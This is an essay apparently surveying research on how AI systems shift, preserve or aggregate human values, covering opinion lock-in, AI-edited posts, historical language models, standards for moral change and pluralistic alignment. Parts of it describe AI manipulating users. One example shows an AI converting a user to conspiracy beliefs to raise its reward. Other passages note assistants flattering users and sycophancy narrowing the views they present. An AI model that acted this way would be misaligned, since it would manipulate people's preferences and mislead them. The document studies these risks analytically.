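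The remedies can therefore conflict. An assistant that gives more weight to what its user said recently will have a more up-to-date picture of that user's values. But a shared chatbot that gives more weight to what its users say has a higher λ₁, which brings the group closer to the threshold for false beliefs. Developers could avoid some of this conflict by separating how a system learns users' preferences from how it learns facts about the world. Users are a good source on their own preferences, such as whether they still prefer to work from home. But if a million users repeat a chatbot's answer about the share of nurses who are men, their agreement is not independent evidence that the answer is correct.

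Separate assistants for each person would weaken the loop. With one user and one AI, the factor is λ₁λ₂, so at least one of them would have to trust the other more than itself for lock-in to occur. But an assistant that serves only one person could also hold that person to their past.

### When AI edits what people tell each other

AI can also influence a group by changing the messages people send each other. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts, with instructions to keep the original voice and meaning. They scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models still shifted the opinions expressed in the posts, mostly in similar ways across companies. Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism. The shifts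 were only moderately correlated (0.41) with the models' answers when asked directly for their opinions. Those answers were positive about atheism, but the models' edits tended to make posts less favourable to it.

The researchers then worked out what would happen in a social network where people keep reading edited posts. In each round, a person's opinion becomes

*s* × original opinion + (1 − *s*) × average of other people's edited posts,

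where *s* is the person's stubbornness. In the simplest case, editing turns an opinion *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)*n*, which pulls it towards a point *n* that the AI treats as neutral. The effect is the same as giving everyone an extra, invisible neighbour who always holds opinion *n*.

If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the final change in average opinion is the effect of one round of editing multiplied by

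(1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*)).

Suppose the average opinion is 0.4, *n* is 0.7 and *m* is 0.9. Editing everyone's posts once would shift their average by 0.03. With a stubbornness of 0.3, the final shift is 1.9 times as large and the average becomes 0.46. With a stubbornness of 0.1, it is 4.7 times as large and the average becomes 0.54, which is on the other side of the issue. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, where 60% of users had Gemma 3 edit their posts on abortion, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the shift from a single round of editing.

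Conversation between people can thus spread an AI's bias instead of diluting it. But this isn't lock-in either, because in the simple case the average would return to 0.4 if the editing stopped. People in this model never forget their original opinions, and that protects them. A similar pull towards the past causes the harm in the model of Tomašev and colleagues. Such a pull is useful when it keeps people from adopting an AI's bias, but not when it keeps them from making a change they have reason to make.

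The simulations also keep the network fixed, whereas real people can choose whom to talk to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) studied people who could move between groups and found that AI assistance could leave them less divided by opinion. How people talked and which groups they joined influenced each other. The paper concludes that the effect on a whole group can't simply be calculated from the effect on each person.

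A platform may have considerable control over the direction of an AI's bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on X, formerly Twitter, in which the model Grok explains other people's posts. They gave Grok 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them, and collected 1,170 claims from its explanations. Of the claims about posts supporting abortion rights, 35% agreed with the post and 10% disagreed. For posts opposing abortion rights, more than half agreed and 4% disagreed.

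The researchers then removed X's four guidelines for the feature one at a time. Most of the bias came from the guideline that Grok should provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the bias was too small to distinguish from chance. X could therefore remove most of this bias by deleting that guideline, but it could introduce a different bias just as easily, and users would see only the explanations.

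## When a change of values is a corruption and when it is an improvement

If engineers in 1800 had built an assistant that faithfully copied the English writing of their day, and people had used it ever since without updating it, it would have kept presenting the practices of 1800 as normal. At that time slavery was legal in Britain's colonies and much of the United States, English law gave a husband control of his wife's property, and doctors bled patients to treat fevers. The writing it copied would have included some objections, such as Olaudah Equiano's 1789 account of his enslavement and Mary Wollstonecraft's 1792 defence of women's rights. But these were minority views, and an assistant that always gave the most likely answer would rarely have repeated them.

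Most people today would say such an assistant had done great harm. Its makers could reply that it had protected their society's values from drift. Both sides could agree on how far values had moved since 1800 but disagree about whether the change was good, so they need a standard for judging it.

### What a model of the past preserves

Researchers have built models like this for later dates. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They warn that the model reflects the values of those texts and can offend people.

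*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When researchers entered the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small model continued with a stereotype of the period, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for local office. A larger model imitated a population study and made up the numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and only 82,000 Jews in the whole province three lines away. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw produced a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. These samples are too few to show how often the prejudice appears unprompted.

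A model can be faithful to old writing without being faithful to the people of the time. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) took 97.68% of its text from Harvard Library's collections and describes the result as "one possible 1913 worldview". *Chronologic* (2026) cautions that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. The assistant from 1800 would mostly have preserved the views of people who could write, found a publisher and had their books kept by a library, and very few enslaved people were among them.

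People's sense of moral change is also unreliable. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found that people consistently think others used to be kinder and more honest, although repeated surveys show little change in how people rate their contemporaries. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to a model could shift this belief. The 240 participants chatted with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict the model's moral verdicts, for example on a married woman who takes a job when her husband already earns enough.

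Before the conversation, the talkie group thought people a century ago had cared more about being kind and honest than people do today, by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. Afterwards, they put the past 0.07 points below the present. In the GPT-5.5 group, the gap only fell from 0.61 to 0.54. The researchers took the second measurement minutes after the conversation, and participants knew which kind of model they had. Talkie's verdicts are also not a survey of opinion in 1930. The experiment shows that a short conversation can change someone's view of the past, but not that the new view is accurate.

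### Two opposed arguments

Much of the concern about bias in AI rests on an argument like this:

1. Human culture contains prejudice.
2. Models copy that prejudice.
3. Models influence the people who use them.
4. So AI entrenches prejudice.

Someone who distrusts AI companies can make the opposite argument:

1. Developers remove what they consider prejudice from their models.
2. Models spread the corrected norms to the people who use them.
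3. So a few people's values displace everyone else's.

Few would deny that culture contains prejudice, and there is good evidence that models copy much of it. The evidence that models influence people is also good, but most of it comes from short experiments in which researchers chose the direction of the influence. Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that models entrench prejudice. If 30% of people hold a prejudice and a model expresses it 30% of the time, its users hear about as much of it as they would from their neighbours. The argument needs an extra premise, such as that the model exaggerates the prejudice or falls behind as opinion changes, as in the models of stagnation.

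The first premise of the opposite argument overstates how much control developers have. For example, feedback training hardly changed GPT-3.5's prejudice against African American English. Corrected norms may also spread less easily than old ones, since Allan and colleagues found that people followed stereotyped advice more readily than advice that went against the stereotype. And if users already share the developers' norms, the model doesn't displace the users' own norms.

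Developers can't avoid the problem by leaving a model alone, because it then passes on the norms of whoever wrote the most text. Leaving it alone may not even be possible. Levine and colleagues tried to keep modern influence out of talkie, and took their first post-training examples from sources such as old etiquette manuals. But they then used one Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They say that this kind of feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and an earlier version spoke in listicles after training.

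Both arguments can hold for the same model. It could entrench a prejudice against a dialect without its developers noticing, while also replacing some users' views on marriage with the developers' own.

### Errors of fact and disputed norms

Some changes are easy to judge because they can be checked against facts. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's output calls a second world war unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. Correcting these errors would be an improvement unless the aim is to study how people wrote in 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* leaves antisemitic output in place because suppressing it would make the models less useful to historians.

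Whether a married woman should take a paid job is a question of values, which no record of events can settle. Many prejudices combine factual claims with norms. For example, the claim that Jewish tavern-keepers spread drunkenness is about behaviour, and evidence could refute it, but the claim that they are unfit for office also involves a norm about who should hold office. Refuting the factual claim removes one reason for the norm, but someone could still defend it on other grounds.

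A developer who corrects only the factual part imposes no values on anyone. Correcting the facts can settle more disagreement than it might seem, because people often defend a norm with false claims. For example, opponents of university education for women argued that women weren't capable of it, until women passed the examinations. The standards below apply to any disagreement that remains once people accept the facts.

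### Loyalty to the original values

The simplest standard treats any departure from the original values as a corruption. One argument for it is that people who ask an assistant for help have not asked it to change them. It can also protect a considered decision. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman called Alice who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. When she later asks for fast food, an assistant that follows this standard will remind her of her decision.

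The assistant from 1800 is the hardest case for this standard, because judging by the values of 1800 would make the abolition of slavery a corruption. The verdict also depends on the starting date, since a British assistant from 1850 would have defended abolition as loyally as the earlier one defended slavery.

An assistant that stays loyal to a person's original values can also harm that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. An assistant loyal to his original ambition would push him into writing poetry and keep him writing even though he hated it.

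### When an AI changes the person who judges it

An AI system that aims to satisfy people can do so by changing what satisfies them. Carroll and colleagues show how with a man called Bob. At each step, an AI can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would score the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, the total after *H* steps of conspiracy theories is

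−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2),

so converting him pays off if the AI plans more than two steps ahead. The table shows how the result over ten steps depends on which Bob does the scoring.

| Whose scores count | Total for ten steps of conspiracy theories | Best choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | leave him alone |
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | convert him |
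| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | convert him |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the case where Bob scores each step as it happens. Assistants trained on people's ratings of finished answers are closer to the case where he scores everything at the end, which may help explain why they flatter people. Using Bob's original preferences seems safe here only because he started out as a sceptic. If he had started out as a believer, the AI would have kept him one and drawn him back if he began to have doubts.

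We can't tell from the scores alone whether Bob has been corrupted. Suppose the AI instead coaxes him into exercise, which he scores at −100 before he starts and +100 once he is used to it. The arithmetic is identical, but most people would call this an improvement. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematics.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight standards for an AI whose users can change. Each standard either allows some objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious lets the AI act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no AI. In the paper's examples, this protects a user named Bob from conspiracy theories, but it would also stop the AI from getting him to exercise. The examples are deliberately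 simple. They prove that each standard can fail, but they don't show how often it would.

### What people would endorse on reflection

Bob's opinion after his conversion is poor evidence because the AI produced it. A better test might be what he would think if he knew more and had time to consider it. One such proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), in which an AI acts on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

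Under this standard, people in 1800 could have been wrong by their own values. Many slave owners professed to treat others as they would want to be treated. If they had understood what plantation life was like for the people they enslaved, some might have turned against slavery without adopting any later century's values. But the standard has trouble with an owner who understood all of this and still approved, because reflection might never have changed that person's mind, and slavery would still have been wrong. The standard is also hard to apply, because nobody can observe what people would think after ideal reflection, so an AI would have to guess.

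In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that an experience such as becoming a parent can teach people things they had no other way to learn, and can change what they care about. Someone without children therefore can't fully work out in advance how they would value life as a parent. Parents who are glad they had children may be glad partly because having them changed their values. Tomašev and colleagues use Paul's argument against assistants that hold people to their current values, because such assistants could keep people from having these experiences.

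Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that people should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Suppose that the would-be poet now rates a poet's life at 8 and an office job at 5. If he became a poet he would rate that life at 1, and if he took the office job he would still rate it at 5. Leaving out his past self and giving his present self a weight of *w*, poetry scores

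8*w* + 1(1 − *w*),

while the office job scores 5 whatever the weight. Poetry wins if *w* is above 4/7, or about 57%.

This takes the future self into account without letting it decide everything, but people who disagree about the weights will reach different answers. An AI that could make the man's future self delighted with any life could also manipulate the result by raising the score of whichever option it preferred.

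### Whether the culture survives

Robin Hanson judges a norm by whether it helps its culture survive, regardless of whether anyone endorses it. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines the reasoning from a 2024 talk, which holds that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures, but that most cultural change now happens within cultures.

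On Overcoming Bias, Hanson applies this to norms and marks of status, but not to songs or technology. One company can try out a new machine, but testing a new norm about marriage takes a whole culture, because one person can't try it out while everyone around them follows the old one. Bad norms disappear when the cultures that hold them fail, so they can spread unchecked if there are few cultures and hardly any fail. Hanson calls this plausible but not obvious. He expects falling fertility to shrink the population and eventually halt innovation, after a bit more than half a century's worth of progress at past rates.

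The argument for this standard is that people are bad at predicting a norm's effects over generations, and that admirable norms won't last if the people who hold them die out. The standard also leads Hanson to see strict control of AI minds as a drawback, since it could prolong cultural drift, and to accept those minds changing their values about as much as humans would have changed theirs without AI.

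But cultures can thrive by doing terrible things. Slavery enriched some states for centuries, and a norm that kept girls out of school might raise the birth rate. By Hanson's standard, both effects would count in favour of the practices that caused them. Evolutionary debunking arguments raise a more general objection, because they treat the evolutionary origin of values as a reason to doubt them. If people hold a value only because it helped their ancestors survive, its success is no evidence that it is right. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what this means for AI. Tomašev and colleagues also score values by how well they fit current conditions, but they say explicitly that they are making no ethical claim.

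Fitness is therefore more useful as a warning than as a standard of right and wrong. Someone who values equality between men and women has a reason to care if societies that practise it are shrinking, but their shrinking doesn't make equality wrong.

### Whether the new values are better

The most direct standard is ethics itself. Abolition was an improvement because slavery wronged the people it enslaved, regardless of what slave owners would have endorsed or how rich they became. Dropping a rule can also be an improvement by this standard, as when people stopped condemning interracial marriage.

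Deciding whose ethics to use is difficult. The makers of the assistant in 1800 would have trusted their own, and developers today could be making mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. Informed people also disagree about what would count as progress on some questions, such as abortion. A company that builds its own answer to such a question into a model used by millions is doing what the second of the two arguments warns about.

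In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid relying on present-day opinion by having AI learn the pattern of moral change from history. They collected texts from 1221 to 2022, almost all in English. For each of the nine centuries, they further trained a small and a large version of Llama 3 on that century's texts and used the models as stand-ins for its people. They then asked the models thousands of questions about morality and worldviews, summarised each model's answers as a list of 19 numbers, and measured how similar two models' values were by the cosine between their lists.

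In the main experiments, which used only the small models, an AI learned century by century from each stand-in's choices between pairs of answers. The researchers compared an AI that adopted the current century's values with AIs that tried to forecast later values. If the 17th-century stand-in rejects an answer (−1) and the 18th-century one prefers it (+1), a straight line through these points gives +3 for the 19th century, so the AI learns to prefer that answer strongly. A more elaborate method fits a curve to three centuries and forecasts two centuries ahead.

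The table shows the results when the AI learned through direct preference optimisation. Each score is a sum of similarities.

| Test | Highest possible score | Adopt current values | Straight-line forecast | Curved forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays close to the current century | 8 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| AI comes close to later centuries | 45 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Stand-ins influenced by the AI come close to later centuries | 45 | 36.7 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

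Forecasting helped only in the last test, and only when the forecast was curved. With reinforcement learning instead, the curved forecast also came closer to later centuries (29.5 against 23.3). Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

The stand-ins are a weak point because they started as Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text. The researchers acknowledge that these models reflect historical values only to a limited extent. When asked how God and the king are related, the 13th-century model began one sentence with "In many monarchies", which sounds more like a modern encyclopaedia than a medieval person.

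A more basic problem is that the scoring treats whatever came later as progress. If fascism had won the Second World War and shaped the writing that followed, an AI that anticipated fascist values would have scored well. The researchers call their approach neutral about the direction of progress, so it can't tell an improvement from a decline. Extending a trend also can't produce a new moral idea, and they think new ideas have been a major source of moral progress. They suggest that AI might help more by assisting with moral philosophy. ProgressGym is therefore better suited to studying how values might change than to judging whether a change would be good.

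### How the change came about

People who disagree about which values are better may still agree on which ways of changing values are fair. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that people's values are changeable by nature and that only some changes are legitimate. AI systems should therefore neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

One possible test of whether a change of values is legitimate is how far people direct it themselves, using reasons and experience they can examine. Someone who turned against slavery after reading Equiano's book would pass. The people whose opinions moved after a biased assistant suggested phrases to them would probably fail, since most of them thought the suggestions were balanced. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty could both object to influencing opinions this way, whichever side it favoured.

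The test also helps with the two opposed arguments. If an assistant openly explains why it rejects a stereotype, and users can argue back or ignore it, they may change their minds without having a value imposed on them. But if it quietly rewrites their posts to fit the same norm, they have a fair complaint even if the norm is good.

But people can reach terrible conclusions through open argument. In the early twentieth century, respected scientists argued publicly for eugenics, and the United States and several European countries passed laws that allowed compulsory sterilisation. To explain why that change was wrong, we have to judge the values themselves as well as the process that led to them. Whether people directed the change themselves can't be the whole test of legitimacy either, because children don't choose the values they grow up with, and few people would call every upbringing illegitimate.

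Influence on a large scale poses a further problem for this standard. Suppose the assistant from 1800 had given each user honest arguments for the majority view, listened to their objections and left the decision to them. Each conversation might have been fair on its own. But if millions of people had heard the same arguments from the same source, Equiano and Wollstonecraft could have found it much harder to persuade anyone.

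## Alignment when people disagree about norms

Chatbots answer moral questions every day, though philosophers may never agree on what makes a change of values an improvement. Suppose a user writes, "My mother can no longer live alone. Should I take her in?" Some families expect children to take in a parent, while others expect them to find the parent a good care home. A norm is contested if some people hold it, others reject it, and they would still disagree if they all accepted the same facts. Here, those facts might include what care homes cost and how healthy their residents are.

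### How an average can please nobody

Suppose 52% of raters think children should take in a parent, 28% think a care home is better, and 20% think the parent should decide. Each rater scores four answers from 0 to 10 and accepts only those they score 6 or higher.

| Answer | "Take her in" group (52%) | "Care home" group (28%) | "Her decision" group (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take her in | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
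| Find a good care home | 1 | 8 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Let her decide | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Every family is different | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The answer "Every family is different" has the highest average, though no group accepts it. If developers chose the majority's favourite instead, every user would read "Take her in", and 48% of people would never get an answer they accept. In politics, people who lose one vote can join a different majority on the next question. But a minority that holds the same unpopular view year after year would lose every time, and its view would be missing from the answers used to train a later model.

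Ordinary training can produce either result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard way of fitting a reward model ranks answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. If ties count as half, "Every family is different" scores 67% and "Take her in" scores 60%, even though 52% of the raters prefer "Take her in" when they compare the two directly. Many developers first reduce the votes on each pair of answers to a single majority label. The ranking then depends on how many of these comparisons an answer wins, and "Take her in" wins all three.

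The match with the Borda count assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models generalise from limited data, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some of these models can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less. The ranking also depends on which candidate answers are included. If a dozen of them were rewordings of "Take her in", that advice would narrowly overtake the vague answer, although nobody's opinion had changed. One remedy is to give less weight to answers with many near-copies.

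### One question answered three ways

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people's different values instead of one averaged set. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three forms and name one after the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.

| Form | What the model should do | How it would answer the user |
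|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | cover all the reasonable views in one reply | explains the case for taking her in, for a care home and for letting her decide |
| Steerable pluralism | follow a perspective that the user chooses | if the user asks for Confucian advice, explains what duty to one's parents requires |
| Distributional pluralism | give each answer as often as a chosen population does | tells 52 users in 100 to take her in, 28 to find a care home and 20 to let her decide |

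The three forms of pluralism would pass on different mixtures of views to a model that learned from the answers. Distributional pluralism preserves the original shares, apart from random drift. An Overton reply that gives each of the three views equal space would raise the 20% view to 33% and lower the majority view to the same share. With steerable pluralism, the mixture depends on what users ask for. If they mostly ask for views they already hold, groups could grow further apart even though every view survives.

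Sorensen and colleagues also discuss the weaknesses of each form. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Someone has to apply that definition, and a careless list of reasonable answers can make a fringe claim look as well supported as its rivals. Steering by broad labels such as nationality can produce stereotypes. Matching a population's opinions requires choosing the population, and it means repeating harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It also makes little sense for personal advice, because the advice a user got about, say, her mother would depend on chance.

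### How well do current models do?

Post-training seems to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with people's answers, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero if the shares giving each answer are identical. For Llama 2 13B, the distance from American answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after post-training. For the Gemma model they tested, it rose from 0.36 to 0.52. Part of the loss may reflect a shift toward Overton pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that on open-ended questions, post-training removed irrelevant content and led to longer answers, which combined points that the original model would have spread over several answers.

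These combined answers still leave out many views. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, had 1,208 Americans write their opinions on some of 60 questions, vote on one another's statements, and rate how well replies from eight models represented them. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a view as covered if its holders rated the reply at least 4 out of 5 on average. On gun control, for example, they found six views. A reply that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score two out of six, or 0.33, although it represented about two-thirds of the people.

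The eight models scored 0.39 on average, and combining the best replies from all of them would have raised the score to only 0.69. They included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models may do better.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging results with more recent models for a narrower goal, political neutrality. It rules out any reply if an alternative would please one side more and the other no less, then defines the neutral reply as the remaining one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated replies on 20 issues, with prompts taken from real Reddit posts.

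| GPT-5.4's reply | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Its default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One short paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval), people rated a reply only slightly lower when it also included their opponents' case. Abortion was the hardest issue, since conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced reply than for one on their own side. Some people object to balance itself, such as the participant who wrote that school vouchers have no place at all and that those who think otherwise "are wrong".

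Stray and colleagues divided each issue into two sides, while Poole-Dayan and colleagues looked for every distinct view. A reply can satisfy both sides of a survey question and still leave out people who reject the question's terms. In the mother's case, a balanced reply about homes and care homes might never mention asking her what she wants.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models' replies covered fewer views when users revealed their beliefs, and attributes this to sycophancy. Someone who tells a model they have already decided on a care home may therefore hear less about the alternatives than someone who is undecided.

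Good overall scores can hide serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, one of which favours an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swapped the two rates would still match the overall figure of 50% but be wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) makes a similar point about combinations of opinions. A model can get the support for two policies right and still miss that supporters of one usually oppose the other. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well models follow organisations' decision policies. In one field, models had similar accuracy but differed greatly in how closely their reasoning followed the policy.

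Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works published up to October 2026. None of those that met their criteria tested whether replies cover the range of views within particular countries or social groups. The evidence about coverage therefore comes largely from Americans as a whole.

### Letting the public write the principles

A developer can also ask the public what a model's rules should be. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried this with 1,002 American adults in 2023. Participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275. They also found two groups of participants whose members tended to vote alike.

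The researchers then scored each rule by multiplying together the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A rule that 80% of each group supports scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A rule supported by 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one has the same 80% support overall, but scores only 0.48. The method therefore penalises rules that a minority group dislikes. They kept rules that scored about 0.72 or higher, equivalent to roughly 85% support in each group.

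The model they trained on the resulting constitution showed less social bias in nine categories than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution it used for its Claude 3 models.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants chose govern everyone. The scoring partly protects a minority large enough to form its own group, but a few dozen dissenters scattered across both groups would hardly affect a score. The method also leaves out the rules that divide the groups, so it settles little about contested norms, and the model relies on whatever it learned about them elsewhere.

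OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's existing rules, the Model Spec, with the views of about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Participants ranked four possible replies to prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

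OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some and postponed or rejected others. This gave the public some influence, but it was limited. OpenAI had chosen the prompts, every participant had to read English, and nobody asked participants afterward whether the proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, though it acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone.

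Both exercises are designed to reduce variety, because their purpose is to find rules that can apply to every conversation. They also give lasting influence to the people who turn votes into rules. A principle that passes this stage affects millions of answers and, through those answers, perhaps the training of later models.

### Drafting common ground

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used a language model to help small groups write a joint statement. Their experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The model drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used a voting rule to select one. Members criticised the winning statement, and the model revised it.

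Participants preferred the model's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Their positions also moved closer together, and the revised statements gave particular weight to dissenters' criticisms. Inviting criticism has an advantage over averaging ratings, because people who dislike "Every family is different" can say what it leaves out.

However, a preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and people can endorse a joint statement because it avoids the point they disagree on. If millions of groups used the same mediator, they might also converge on the compromises it tends to produce. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a related risk in AI-edited posts, where small shifts accumulated as people influenced one another. Common-ground drafting suits decisions that a group has to make together, such as a town's budget, but is less suited to the user's question because other families don't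 need to agree with hers.

### What voting theory can settle

Social choice theory studies rules for combining people's preferences into a collective decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the same 23 voters can produce three different winners, depending on the rule. Suppose the voters rank three answers to the user: take her in (A), find a care home (B) and let her decide (C).

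| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the answers two at a time. Most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, so the majorities form a cycle. The rule discards the narrowest majority, A's win over B, which leaves B in first place.

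No rule can avoid all such problems. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking of three or more options. He required that if everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking places it higher, and that the order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet both conditions always copy the same person's ranking.

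*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this to training on human feedback and concludes that no unique voting rule would let developers treat all raters equally. It also applies a theorem by Amartya Sen, which shows that letting people decide their own private matters can conflict with respecting preferences that everyone shares. According to the paper, democratic training could protect at most one rater's private ethics from being overruled by the others.

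*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats such theorems as warnings that don't settle the question for AI. Arrow's proof applies to a single ranking for everybody, while an assistant can list several answers, answer different people differently or choose at random. Halpern and colleagues discuss one random method, the maximal lottery, which no alternative beats on average in head-to-head votes. For the 23 voters, it would choose A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%.

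Random choice doesn't necessarily protect minorities. In the earlier example with three groups, "Take her in" beats every alternative by at least 52% to 48%, so the maximal lottery would choose it every time. Choosing a rater at random and giving that person's favourite answer would instead produce the three groups' answers 52%, 28% and 20% of the time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves, for a simplified class of models, that one set of parameters can have the same expected effect on people as this random choice.

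Better feedback might help more than a better rule. If raters each compare one pair of answers and split evenly, they may all be indifferent, or half may love what the other half hates. Halpern and colleagues report that under mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to tell these situations apart. Developers could then choose an answer worth 2 to everybody over one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Adding the ratings makes the two answers equal, but multiplying them favours the one with broad appeal (2 × 2 against 3 × 1). Choosing whether to add or multiply requires a judgment about fairness that can't be settled mathematically.

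### Norms that depend on where people are

All these methods look for the right way to combine or display people's values. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) start instead with how people decide what to do. They argue that people mostly act by asking, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this one, and that they learn the answer from examples and others' approval or disapproval. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service agent, even when everyone has the same values.

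On this view, groups with different values can live together without agreeing on what is ultimately right, because they share conventions for particular settings. An assistant should therefore learn what is appropriate in each setting and keep learning as the norms change. For example, an assistant in a hospital's discharge service might explain the care that the mother is entitled to, while one in a religious community's app might explain what the community expects of children. Each community would govern its own assistants within limits set by wider institutions.

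The theory explains why a single list of values fits so many situations badly. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related argument that the three forms of pluralism pay too little attention to how roles, institutions and power shape people's values. But people within a community also disagree. A daughter who doesn't want to give up her job may get little help from an assistant that has learned mainly from her elders' approval. The theory also needs an assistant that can recognise which community's norms apply. Leibo and colleagues argue for this approach but don't report trials of a working assistant.

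Assistants that follow local norms would preserve variety between communities but might reduce it within them. They could also separate communities from one another, because people would seldom hear another group's reasons. Updating the norms guards against stagnation, much as adaptive alignment does, but an assistant that adapts too quickly to what people approve of could spread a passing fashion.

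### Who decides now

For most users, the developer decides how a model handles disagreement about norms. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Claude should offer balanced information on contested political questions and normally keep its own opinions on them to itself, while stating clear facts plainly. This is closest to Overton pluralism. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a rule that a model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which is closer to steerable pluralism.

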